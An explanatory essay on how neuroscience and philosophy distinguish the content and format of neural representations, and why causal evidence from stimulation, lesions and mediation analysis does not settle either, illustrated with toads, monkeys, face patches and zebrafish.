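# Representational format and content: why causal evidence does not settle what a neural state represents

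## Representation, vehicle, format and content

In neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside an animal, a person or a machine that stands for something else, usually something in the outside world. Scientists appeal to representations to explain behaviour. A rat finds its way to the cheese because some pattern of activity in its brain stands for the layout of the maze, and a self-driving car stops because some state of its software stands for a red light. A simpler but much disputed case is the frog, which snaps at worms and flies but also at a cardboard dummy with roughly the right shape and movement. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect that moves like one, and will starve surrounded by food that keeps still. They also found fibres in its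 optic nerve that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Physiologists have known for decades which part of the brain receives such signals and triggers the snap, but nobody has settled what the neurons there represent, or in what form. They might represent food, a fly, or any small, dark, moving thing.

### The terms

The claim that the frog's neurons represent food goes beyond anything an electrode can record. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use *internal state* to mean any measured state of a system, such as activity in a patch of brain on a scan or the activation of units in an artificial neural network. Calling something an internal state leaves open whether it represents anything.

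A *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern that does the representing. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*, lists single neurons, the joint activity of a population and synchronized firing among the vehicles that researchers have proposed. He uses the word a little more loosely, for anything that might carry content, so a state can be called a vehicle before anyone has decided whether it carries any. A vehicle does not generally share the properties of what it represents. The word "green" can be printed in black ink, and neurons that represent green need not be green.

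*Content* is what a representation is about, or what it presents as being the case. The content of the concept *dog* is dogs. The content of someone's perception that a cab is approaching is a state of affairs, and only contents of this second kind can be true or false. Contents can also be instructions. One could read the signal in the frog's brain as a report (*food there*), as a command (*snap there*), or as both at once, and theorists call states that are both "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Martínez separates what makes a state a representation at all from what determines what it is about. Most researchers accept that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, represent places and not days of the week, but finding a principle that yields this answer is a separate problem.

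*Format* is the form in which a vehicle carries its content, and it determines which operations can readily use that content. The best-known dispute about format concerns mental imagery. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held that when someone pictures her kitchen, the state in her brain is built like a description, while Stephen Kosslyn held that it is built like a picture. They could disagree about this while agreeing that the state was about the kitchen.

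Representations outside the head, such as maps and written directions, show that format and content vary independently. A sketch map can show the walk from a railway station to a museum, and so can written directions such as "left out of the station, second right, over the bridge". Their content is nearly the same, although a sketch usually specifies angles and distances that the directions leave open. They differ in what a walker can easily do with them. With the map, she can find the way back by following the line in the other direction, and can see that the museum is roughly north of the station. With the directions, she has to reverse the steps and swap every left and right, and the museum's bearing is harder to work out, but she can dictate them over the telephone. Conversely, street maps of Oslo and Lisbon from the same publisher have different contents but share a format, with the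 same scale, symbols and ways of reading off a distance. A scientist could therefore know that a state in a rat's brain was map-like without knowing what it was a map of, or know that it was about the route to the cheese without knowing whether it was more like a map or a list of turns.

### Being wrong

A state misrepresents when it represents things as being other than they are. Martínez's examples are scrub jays misled about where their food is hidden and people who take a white wall to be red. Most theorists think a theory of representation must allow for such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers, especially Paul Grice, have often regarded the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing. On this view, a state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false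 on other days.

Many things carry information without being able to misrepresent. Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles, in a sense of "means" that does not allow for falsehood. If Colleen's spots come from an allergy, they did not mean measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning even when she is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the source of this example, treats thoughts as being like the sentence in this respect. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds and the state, given suitable background circumstances, makes it certain, so an indication cannot be false.

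The simplest causal theory of content, on which a mental state represents whatever always causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose Joan has a type of belief that cats normally cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would like to say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if a fox can cause the belief, then what always causes it is a cat or a small fox. The theory therefore makes that the belief's content, so Joan is right. The same reasoning applies to any apparent mistake, because whatever caused it becomes part of the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Martínez, who makes the same point with a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp, remarks that nobody has ever held the theory in so crude a form, but more refined theories face the same difficulty.

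Requiring a representation to have effects as well as the right cause does not help much. In a row of dominoes, the first knocks over the second and the second knocks over the third. The second domino's fall has the right cause and drives what happens next, but we gain nothing by calling it a representation, for the third domino, of the first one's fall. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) draws the lesson that a state that represents something must be able to occur without being an effect of that thing, which is what allows it to misrepresent.

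The argument works only against theories that demand a perfect link between state and world. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, points out that if a belief has a content just when the two are positively correlated, error is possible, because a positive correlation need not be perfect. But correlation does not pick out the content, so it does not settle which occurrences are errors. Suppose an animal meets 40 dogs, 10 foxes and 50 other things, and a state in its brain occurs for 38 of the dogs, 5 of the foxes and 1 of the others. The state occurs for 95 per cent of the dogs but only 44 per cent of everything the animal meets, so it correlates with dogs, and if its content is *dog*, 6 of its 44 occurrences are errors. It also correlates with the wider class of dogs and foxes (86 per cent), and if that is its content, only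 1 is an error. It even correlates weakly with foxes alone (50 per cent), and if that is its content, 39 are errors. Sober, Shapiro and Roche treat the choice between X and X-or-Y as a further question, and they use natural selection to help answer it.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

Many scientists would reply that they use the word "representation" in a less demanding sense than this, and that it serves them well. Baker and colleagues sort these usages by separating four things people mean when they call a state a representation.

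Suppose a rat is looking for food in a maze. A state in its brain *carries information* about a feature of the maze if the state depends statistically on that feature. The information is *useful* if it bears on the rat's goals. The position of the walls is useful, while their texture normally becomes useful only if the rat gives up on the maze and starts looking for a good place to climb out. Information is in a *usable format* if later processes could readily access it, which many neuroscientists test by checking whether a weighted sum of the activity recovers the feature. The state is *actually used* if it has a causal effect downstream, either directly on behaviour or on memory and other internal processes.

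Information can be relevant to an animal, easy to read out, or used by later processes without being all three. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, which matters for nearly everything an animal does, but in a tangled form that later stages of the visual system have to rework before a simple readout can extract it. Information about the texture of the maze wall may be easy to read out but irrelevant to the rat. A state might also carry highly relevant information in an accessible form and still have no effect, because no later process uses it.

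Baker and colleagues then arrange existing practice into three levels. At Level 1, *representations as information*, any state that carries information about something represents it. Activity in the middle layer of an artificial network represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Machine learning researchers commonly use the term this way, which lets them compare the mathematical properties of different representations without first arguing about what a representation is. But this notion is too broad to single out one thing that a state represents. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one represent, at this level, an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture all at once. Causes also represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Nor does this notion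 account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup that is on the right, but her visual states depend on what is in front of her just as tightly as anyone else's, so there is no statistical reason to call any of them a misrepresentation.

In practice, scientists seldom attribute everything that Level 1 would allow. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, give the example of retinal cells, which respond to pressure as well as light, so people see patches of light when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists describe these cells as representing only light, because only the response to light has to do with seeing.

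That restriction belongs to Level 2, *representations as usable*, where a state must hold information relevant to the system's goals, or hold it in a form that the system could use, or both. Error becomes possible at this level. The fusiform face area, a part of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responded in just the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. (In the cited experiment, the responses differed somewhat.) At Level 1, the area would represent *face or face-like thing* and would be right both times. If we add the hypothesis that its job is to help people find other people, the response to the socket is a mistake, even though the recordings are the same. Level 2 also provides no way to settle a disagreement between two scientists who assign the area different jobs.

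At Level 3, *representations as used*, a state counts as a representation only if it makes a causal difference. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about the motion, but only those that contribute to the judgement qualify, and researchers identify them by interfering with the neurons. Pohl, Walker, Barack and colleagues (2024) set a similar condition in a related scheme in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. There, a state that represents the ripeness of an apple is functional if the decision to eat the apple draws on it, which has to be judged in causal terms. Error at Level 3 is tied to particular failures. If a hand closes on empty air, the misrepresentation is whichever state had the effect that would have suited a solid object. Level 3 also allows a different account of the prism glasses.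 Baker and colleagues suggest that nothing may be wrong with the wearer's visual states and that the fault lies in how the rest of her brain uses them, which they call misuse.

Baker and colleagues hold that the three levels are neither ranked nor nested, and that no level is reserved for real representations. Each supports research that the others do not. For example, someone may memorize a phrase in a foreign language purely by its sound. Level 3 excludes the stored pattern because it does little for her at first, but Level 2 includes it, and anyone who wants to explain how she later learns the language will need it. Level 2 also includes states that fit Level 1 poorly, such as a mouse's rehearsal of a path it has never walked, which is hard to describe as information about its present surroundings. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also accept that usage varies, but they attribute the variety to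 unfinished science. Nobody yet knows what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like, so nobody is in a position to fix the meaning of "representation". They think further experiments may well narrow its usage, whereas Baker and colleagues see no particular reason why it should narrow, since people will go on having different projects.

The danger is sliding from one level to another. A neuroscientist may find that some activity correlates with a stimulus, which is a Level 1 result, and call it a representation in a way that implies the brain uses it. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the opposite. The group was small and self-selected, but one would expect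 this result if it is easier to believe that the brain uses a representation than to find evidence that it does.

Baker and colleagues conclude that showing that a system uses a state leaves the state's format and content open. They think any claim about either one depends on hypotheses about the system's goals and what its parts contribute to them. Their example is the optic tectum, the main visual centre of the frog's brain. Experiments established long ago that it responds to moving dark spots and helps to produce the snap. These experiments did not reveal the format of the representation, and Baker and colleagues doubt that anything short of much more precise interventions would. Nor did they settle whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving objects", which is still debated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests, by contrast,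 that in at least some cases a vehicle's causal role captures its content.

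## Causal mediation and causal profile

Suppose a researcher records from a toad's brain and finds a group of cells that fire strongly whenever a worm is in view. The toad usually strikes when the cells fire and usually sits still when they are quiet. The cells may help to produce the strike, but the recordings fit other explanations too. The cells might receive a copy of the signal that causes the strike but have no effect on the strike themselves. They might respond to the strike just after it begins. Or hunger might excite the cells and, separately, make the toad readier to strike.

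Pohl and colleagues describe similar rival explanations in the apple example in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. When a person decides whether to eat an apple, activity may spill over from the area that represents its ripeness into another area, and a third may monitor what the person does. Recordings from either of these other areas could show information about ripeness, although the decision depends on neither. Observation alone cannot exclude such cases, because an unrecorded state may always explain the correlation.

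An *intervention* sets the state from outside while the rest of the system runs as usual. The experimenter makes the toad's cells fire when there is no worm, on trials picked at random. If the cells only receive a copy of the signal, the toad will sit still. If it strikes, hunger cannot be the explanation, because the toad was on average no hungrier on those trials than on the others. But the intervention must affect the strike only through the cells. If current from an electrode spreads to the nerves of the jaw, the toad will snap whatever the cells do. So researchers also stimulate nearby sites, or shine the same light on animals whose cells do not respond to light.

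### Total and indirect effects

A state *mediates* the effect of an input on an output if it carries some of that effect. To measure how much, let X be 1 when a worm is present and 0 when there is none, let M be the state of the cells, and let Y be 1 if the toad strikes and 0 if it does not. M(1) is the state the cells would be in with a worm present, and M(0) is their state without one. Y(x, m) is the value Y would have if X were x and the cells were in state m. E stands for an average over many trials, so E[Y] is the proportion of trials on which the toad strikes.

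The *total effect* of the worm is the difference it makes when nobody interferes with the cells:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Suppose the toad strikes on 80 per cent of trials with a worm and 10 per cent of trials without one. The total effect of the worm on striking is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

The *indirect effect* is the part that the cells can produce on their own. The experimenter keeps the worm away but sets the cells to the state that a worm would have produced:

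IE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

If the toad now strikes on 70 per cent of trials, the indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Setting the cells reproduces six-sevenths of the worm's effect with no worm present. Once the cells are in this state, a real worm raises the rate only from 70 to 80 per cent, perhaps through smell or another visual pathway.

This does not show that a toad without these cells would lose six-sevenths of the effect. To measure that loss, the experimenter has to do the reverse, showing the toad a worm while holding the cells at M(0). Suppose the toad still strikes on 45 per cent of trials.

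| | Cells at M(1) | Cells at M(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm present | 80% | 45% |
| No worm | 70% | 10% |

Holding the cells at M(0) takes the toad from 0.80 to 0.45, a drop of only 0.35. Both 0.60 and 0.35 are reasonable measures of how much of the effect the cells carry. They differ because smell, or another route, compensates for much of the loss. Roughly, stimulating neurons gives an estimate of the larger figure, and damaging or silencing them gives an estimate of the smaller one. A researcher who only made lesions in this toad would therefore judge the cells to be little more than half as important as a researcher who only stimulated them would.

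Researchers cannot run the same trial on a real toad both with and without a worm, so they compare averages. They also cannot put the cells exactly into M(1), because an electrode drives many neurons at once, often in a pattern the brain would not produce by itself. Baker and colleagues count this coarseness among the main obstacles to causal claims about brains. In an artificial network, an experimenter can copy the state from one run to another, unit by unit.

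### Decoding, mediation and the causal profile

Researchers may know only that a decoder can recover some feature of the world from a neural state. It takes more work to show that the state mediates an effect on behaviour, and more still to establish its *causal profile*, which consists of everything that would cause the state and everything the state would cause, under actual and possible interventions.

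Decoding a feature from a state shows that the state carries information about it, but failing to decode it shows little because, as Pohl and colleagues explain, a decoder's accuracy sets only a lower limit on how much information the state carries. A linear decoder, for instance, will miss a U-shaped relationship, however tight it is. For the same reason, a decoder that recovers ripeness better than colour does not prove that the state carries more information about ripeness.

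A successful decoder also does not show that the brain uses the information. Neurons in many visual areas respond to the small differences between the images in the two eyes, which one form of depth perception relies on. In *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) noted that the existence of such neurons does not guarantee that they contribute to perceived depth, since some may have other roles. According to Baker and colleagues, experiments have confirmed the general point that some decodable information has no causal effect. *Representation with a capital 'R'* reserves the capital letter for states that a system functionally uses, and argues that common methods in neuroscience and artificial intelligence tend to study encoding instead.

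*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes an experiment on one man's fusiform face area, where researchers had used recordings to identify three face-selective sites. When they stimulated one site, he saw his own face change in the mirror, and he also reported perceiving a face while his eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two, about a centimetre away, distorted nothing. His brain may still use those two sites, since the current may have failed to produce any pattern that later areas could take up, and a subtler intervention might have had an effect. But the result shows that a site's selectivity for faces is a poor guide to what stimulating it will do.

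Mediation is stronger evidence than decoding, but it still concerns a particular input and output. The indirect effect of 0.60 in the toad is one part of the cells' causal profile. The rest includes whether beetles and twigs also excite the cells, whether weaker stimulation produces fewer or slower strikes, and whether stimulation still works on a toad that has just eaten. It also includes how stimulation affects the toad's posture and heart rate, and what happens if a shadow like a heron's passes over at the same time.

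Two states can have the same indirect effect but different causal profiles. Suppose one group of cells in a toad detects worms and signals a second group, which launches the strike. Stimulating either group might raise the strike rate from 10 to 70 per cent, but suppose only the first also makes the toad turn towards worms that are out of range and remember where it last saw one. These further effects are the reason to treat the groups differently, and measuring strikes alone would not reveal them. Baker and colleagues say scientists must establish the particular causal profile that a proposed content implies before they can claim that a system uses a state in that way. But even a complete profile may not decide between rival contents, because they can imply the same one.

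### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Pohl and colleagues organize the evidence that neuroscientists offer for representations along four dimensions. They write s for the feature that a state might represent (the ripeness of the apple), n for other features, r for the neural response and b for behaviour. Three of the dimensions concern how r relates to s and n, and they state these in terms of information theory. The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

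H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(s | r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains once r is known, and the *mutual information* between them is the amount by which knowing r reduces the uncertainty:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

*Sensitivity* is the proportion of the uncertainty about the feature that the neural response removes. A sensitivity of 1 means that anyone who knew the response could tell without error whether the apple was ripe.

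Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

*Specificity* divides the same numerator by the variability of the response, so it gives the proportion of that variability that ripeness explains.

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

*Invariance* measures how little the response depends on other features once ripeness is fixed. It equals 1 if the other features explain nothing further about the response, both among ripe apples and among unripe ones.

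Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

An invented example shows how these measures can differ. Half the apples are ripe, and among both ripe and unripe apples, half come in red packaging and half in blue. The response has four equally common levels, one for each combination of ripeness and packaging. It has 2 bits of entropy, and ripeness accounts for 1 of them, so its sensitivity to ripeness is 1 and its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to packaging is 0, since packaging explains everything about the response that ripeness does not. If random noise instead of packaging decided between the two levels available for ripe apples and the two for unripe apples, sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, but invariance would rise to 1.

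A response can also look sensitive to one feature because it depends on another. Take a variety of apple that turns red as it ripens, and an area of the brain that responds to redness. The response predicts ripeness well. To expose the mistake, an experimenter can use a variety that may stay green when ripe and look at apples of a single colour. This gives *conditional sensitivity*:

Conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

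For the area that responds to redness, the result is 0, because among apples of one colour its response does not indicate which are ripe. The method depends on the experimenter thinking to include colour, and if the analysis omits a relevant feature, the results may favour the wrong one.

*Functionality*, the fourth dimension, is the causal requirement that later processes use the response. The best test is to intervene on the response and see what changes, which need not be behaviour. For example, when researchers stimulated neurons in monkeys' frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, corresponding neurons in visual area V4 carried more information about the visual stimulus.

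One of their worked cases is numerosity, the number of items in a collection. There is good causal evidence that the parietal cortex deals with numerosity. People with damage there have trouble processing numbers of things, and magnetic stimulation of the area impairs healthy people in the same way. Monkeys stopped responding to numerosity when researchers chemically inactivated their numerosity-sensitive neurons. Recordings also show that parietal activity is sensitive to the number of items. But researchers have long disputed whether the neurons represent numerosity. In one imaging study, the number that a patch of cortex preferred depended on how large the items were. In another, overlapping areas responded to both the value of a printed numeral and its physical size. The neurons may therefore represent a blend of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right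 if the population as a whole allows later processes to read out number alone, but only when the task calls for it. Both sides can agree that the neurons are functional while disagreeing about whether their response to number is invariant to other properties, such as size.

### Stimulating and silencing the brain

The classic experiments concern the middle temporal area (MT), a region of a monkey's visual cortex in which most neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) asked whether chemical damage to MT impairs judgements of motion, whether its neurons are sensitive enough to account for how well monkeys judge motion, and whether electrical stimulation can shift the judgements. They answered yes to all three questions, whereas decoding would have answered only the second.

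In the stimulation experiments, researchers trained rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of a random-looking field of dots whose overall motion was barely detectable (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992, *Microstimulation in visual area MT*). Nearby neurons in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so a small current can excite a group of them together. When Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990, *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*) excited such a group, the monkeys reported its preferred direction more often, even though the dots were no different.

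Because the monkeys chose between fixed alternatives, this result alone cannot show that the stimulation changed what they took the motion to be. Their choices would also have shifted if the current had simply favoured one answer, whatever they saw. Other parts of the causal profile help distinguish these possibilities. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, by looking at one of two targets. Stimulation sped up decisions in favour of the neurons' preferred direction and slowed decisions in favour of the opposite one. The current seems to have acted like extra evidence, which the monkeys weighed against the evidence for the opposite direction. In another experiment, the animals could report any direction, so the current could not favour one of a few fixed answers. Their reports reflected the combined influence of neurons with widely different preferred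 directions, which suggests that later processes do not simply follow the most active group of neurons.

Pohl and colleagues cite the effect of MT stimulation on perceived direction as evidence that MT represents motion direction. They also argue that the lateral intraparietal area represents the strength of the evidence about motion, citing an experiment in which stimulating this area changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. But stimulating MT also changes the speed of reports, so an effect on speed cannot distinguish the two contents. The case for assigning the two areas different contents has to come from the rest of their profiles.

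Stimulation of the human face area has produced the most vivid results, because people can describe what they see. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) worked with a neurosurgical patient who had electrodes along the underside of his brain for medical reasons. They first used recordings to find which electrodes responded strongly to faces and which responded more to colour. When they stimulated the face-selective sites while he looked at various objects, he reported seeing illusory faces, and stimulating the colour sites produced illusory rainbows. Discover's *Facephenes brain stimulation creates phantasmal faces* gives his age as 26 and lists an orange soccer ball and a featureless box among the objects. The faces appeared on top of the objects, which did not seem to him to change. This is one patient's own account, but unlike a shift in a monkey's choices,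 it tells us that the effect was specific in kind (a face, not a vague disturbance of vision) and left the perception of other things unchanged.

In monkeys, the effects are less clear-cut. The part of the temporal lobe that deals with objects contains several small face patches, which researchers locate with brain scans. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, stimulated these patches while monkeys judged whether pictures matched. Stimulation strongly distorted the perception of faces when the electrode was at the centre of a patch. It did not affect the perception of many other objects, but it did change how the monkeys perceived some, including apples, whose outline could be that of a face, and cartoon houses, which look a little like faces. In data pooled from 14 sessions with two monkeys, stimulation affected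 judgements of faces more at more face-selective spots. There was no such correlation for apples, citrus fruit, pots or clocks.

Stimulation even altered the perception of certain objects that did not activate the patch. A state's causal profile includes both what it responds to and what it can influence, and here the patch could influence the perception of more objects than it responded to. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the representation of facial identity is confined to the face patches, but that activity there can also affect the perception of objects represented elsewhere. One could also read the same data as showing that the patches represent a broader class of rounded, face-compatible shapes. The effect on objects that do not activate the patch counts against this reading, though perhaps not decisively, since an artificial current can push neurons into patterns that no picture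 would cause.

Silencing a patch has given a narrower result. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports that injecting muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into one of twelve face patches, in only one hemisphere, made monkeys worse at detecting faces in natural scenes. This happened even though the monkeys could look around freely, which should have helped them compensate. Their detection of bodies and other objects did not get worse, and injections outside the patch had no such effect. The silenced neurons therefore contribute to finding faces in a way that the other patches do not fully replace.

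The closest real counterpart to the imagined toad is the zebrafish larva. At about a week old, it hunts by turning both eyes inward, swimming towards its prey in short bouts and then lunging. In *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019) partly held larvae in gel, showed them small moving spots that resembled prey and recorded activity across much of the visual system. Some neurons responded to the spots whether or not the fish went on to hunt. Others became active when a hunt began but responded weakly, or not at all, to a spot that the fish ignored. Many of these were in the pretectum, a small region next to the optic tectum.

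The researchers then used optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light makes them fire. In each of 70 free-swimming larvae, they stimulated a single pretectal neuron. In 23 of the larvae, this set off hunting with no prey in the water. These 23 hunted on a median of 18.1 per cent of trials with the light on, and on none with it off. None of 16 larvae without the protein hunted in response to the light. The hunting sequences lasted about as long as real hunts for *Paramecium*, with similar eye positions and tail movements, and some ended in a lunge. Stimulating a group of these neurons was more effective, producing inward eye movements on about 55 per cent of trials within a tenth of a second, whereas stimulating single neurons took around four seconds.

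When Antinucci and colleagues destroyed about 90 per cent of the labelled neurons with a laser, the larvae caught less prey, began fewer hunts and gave up sooner. They swam at the same speed as before and still fled from a looming shape, so the damage had not weakened them in general. In terms of the toad example, this study comes close to filling in both the stimulation and lesion cells of the table. But the researchers regard the neurons as a command system that launches the hunt after the fish has perceived its prey, not as a representation of prey. The recordings support this view, since the neurons were almost silent when a spot appeared and the fish did nothing. Without the recordings, the stimulation and lesion results would have fitted a prey detector just as well.

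### A stroke and a hallucinated worm

Baker and colleagues contrast two cases to show that mediation is not enough for content. A stroke might alter an animal's capture of prey, but not because of anything the damaged tissue represents. If someone stimulated exactly the right neurons, the animal might hallucinate a worm and strike at it, and the content of its neural state would then explain the strike. They say little about what makes the difference, beyond observing that it takes more than mediation. The toad can help explain it.

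Suppose a stroke damages some of the toad's worm-sensitive cells, so that they fire weakly when a worm appears, and the toad now strikes at worms on 50 per cent of trials instead of 80. With the stroke in place of the worm as the cause, the total effect is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. If an experimenter weakens the same cells to the same degree in a healthy toad and finds the same drop, the indirect effect is also −0.30, and the cells mediate the stroke's whole effect on striking. The stimulation that raised the rate from 10 to 70 per cent also works through those cells, so the two cases are alike by the standard of mediation.

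Damage can provoke movements as well as suppress them, so the stroke and the stimulation don't differ because one suppresses striking and the other provokes it. If a scar in the toad's brain set off bursts of activity that made its jaws snap at nothing, that would hardly count as a hallucination. It also doesn't matter that the stroke is an accident and the stimulation is deliberate. By luck, a burst of activity from the scar might put the cells into the same state that a worm would produce. If the toad then struck, it would be responding to an illusory worm as much as the toad with the electrode. The same would be true if random noise put the cells into that state.

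The relevant causal evidence is how the effect varies with the state. The worm-sensitive cells have different patterns of activity for a worm on the left and a worm on the right, or for one nearby and one at a distance. If the experimenter induces the pattern for a worm on the left, the toad should turn left. If she induces the pattern for a distant worm, it should approach before it strikes. A stroke that makes the toad strike less often doesn't produce this kind of variation, because no feature of a worm corresponds to more or less damage. Stimulating MT neurons does produce it, since the shift in a monkey's reports depends on which direction the neurons prefer. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment with similar results for hippocampal place cells. Researchers stimulated cells that normally fire at a place where a rat had found a reward or had started out, and the rat behaved as would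 suit that place although it was somewhere else.

The worm pattern should also affect the toad through the processes that normally take up the cells' signal, and it should combine with the toad's other states as a real sighting would. A toad that has just eaten should be less inclined to strike at the illusory worm, as it would be with a real one, and it should break off if a heron appears. If the toad snaps regardless of hunger or danger, the current has probably bypassed the processes that use the cells' signal and acted on the machinery for striking.

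These tests still do not distinguish a signal that there is prey from a command to hunt. Stimulating a single pretectal neuron in a zebrafish produces an orderly hunt, and the direction of the first turn depends on the neuron's type and which side of the brain it is on. If Antinucci and colleagues are right that these neurons come after perception, the fish may be hunting without hallucinating anything, even though a full hunting sequence in an empty dish looks very like a response to hallucinated prey. To make the case for a hallucination, one would want to excite the neurons that respond to prey-like spots whether or not the fish hunts, and check whether this produced all the normal effects of seeing prey, not just the hunt.

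Saying that a toad behaves in a way that would "suit" a worm also requires a view about what counts as success for the toad, just as calling the face area's response to a socket an error required a view about the area's job. A strike at an empty patch of moss is the cells' mistake if their job is to report food, but not if their job is only to launch strikes.

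## Format, and why causal evidence leaves it open

Suppose experimenters had shown that a toad's worm-sensitive cells carry the worm's direction, and that inducing the pattern for any direction makes the toad turn that way. The cells could still carry the direction in several forms. Each direction might have its own cell, so that a worm 30 degrees to the left excites one cell and a worm at 40 degrees excites its neighbour. A single cell might fire faster the further left the worm is. Or a handful of cells might work like binary digits, with each combination of active and silent cells standing for a different direction. With suitable wiring to the muscles, all three kinds of toad would turn by the same amount.

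### Accounts of format

People usually describe formats by comparing them with representations outside the head. A *sentence-like* format has separate parts that combine by rules, so the same parts in a different order can have a different content, as in "Anna chased Ben" and "Ben chased Anna". In an *iconic* format, parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing represented, as parts of a photograph of a horse show parts of the horse. Kosslyn calls the format of mental images *depictive*, which also requires distances within the representation to preserve distances within the object. In an *analogue* format, some quantity in the representation varies continuously, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does.

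Theorists disagree about what determines a representation's format. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) sort existing theories into those based on the kind of content, the properties of the vehicle, or the way vehicles map onto contents. These theories can classify the same representation differently. A digital thermometer that reads 21.5 uses discrete digits, so its format is not analogue on a vehicle-based theory. But it is analogue on Christopher Peacocke's account, which defines analogue representations as those that represent magnitudes, such as temperature.

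Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think such disputes lean too heavily on intuitions about words and pictures. On their account, a format is a *computational profile*, meaning the values each vehicle in a system can take and how the value of one vehicle limits the values of others. Physical differences count only if later processes respond to them. The voltage in a computer's memory varies continuously, but the circuits that read it distinguish only two ranges, so the vehicle has two values. A computational profile covers much less than a causal profile, since it leaves out what in the world causes the states.

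Place cells show how the account works. Cells for neighbouring places are likely, but not certain, to activate one another, and they do not lie next to each other in the brain as the places do in the room. The hippocampal system also seems to handle non-spatial tasks, such as those involving "distances" between concepts. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani therefore describe its format as a partly connected array with a random element, and think it is misleading to call it map-like. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* adds that a public map has to communicate something to a reader, whereas the parts of a brain that use an internal representation respond to it mechanically.

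Format matters to explanation because it determines which operations take few steps. Female baboons keep track of changes in their hierarchy, which ranks families and the members within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested in 2009 that they represent it with something like a family tree. If one family of five rises above another family of five, a single swap updates the tree, whereas a list of sentences stating who outranks whom would need 25 corrections. Camp also noted that baboons show little sign elsewhere of the general abilities that a language-like code would give them. These are good reasons to prefer the tree, but they are not decisive, because a baboon might have a list and a very fast way of correcting it.

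### What a simple decoder can read out

Many neuroscientists test for format with a *linear classifier*, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Many researchers treat this as a rough approximation of what the next stage of the brain could compute in one step.

The smallest example of information that a linear classifier cannot fully extract uses two neurons, *a* and *b*. Each is active (1) or silent (0) with equal probability, independently of the other. The feature *y* is 1 when exactly one of them is active (*y* = *a* XOR *b*). The table also includes a third neuron, *c*, which is active only when both *a* and *b* are.

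| *a* | *b* | *y* = *a* XOR *b* | *c* = *a* AND *b* | *a* + *b* − 2*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who knows both *a* and *b* knows *y*, so together they carry the full bit of information about it. Either neuron alone carries none, because *y* is 1 half the time whether that neuron is active or silent.

A linear classifier with weights *v* and *w* and threshold *t* cannot get all four rows right from *a* and *b* alone. To output no in the first row, it needs *t* to be at least 0. To output yes in the second and third rows, it needs *w* and *v* each to exceed *t*. But then *v* + *w* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the classifier also outputs yes in the last row, where the right answer is no. Its best possible accuracy is 75 per cent, which it reaches with both weights at 1 and a threshold of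 0.5.

With *c* included, weights of 1, 1 and −2 give exactly *y*, as the last column shows. Adding *c* changes the format but adds no information, because *a* and *b* determine it. The change in format affects the distances between patterns, which researchers use to compare formats across brains and networks. Without *c*, the squared distance between the patterns for "both silent" and "both active" is 2, as is the squared distance between the patterns for "only *a*" and "only *b*". Adding *c* increases the first distance to 3 and leaves the second at 2.

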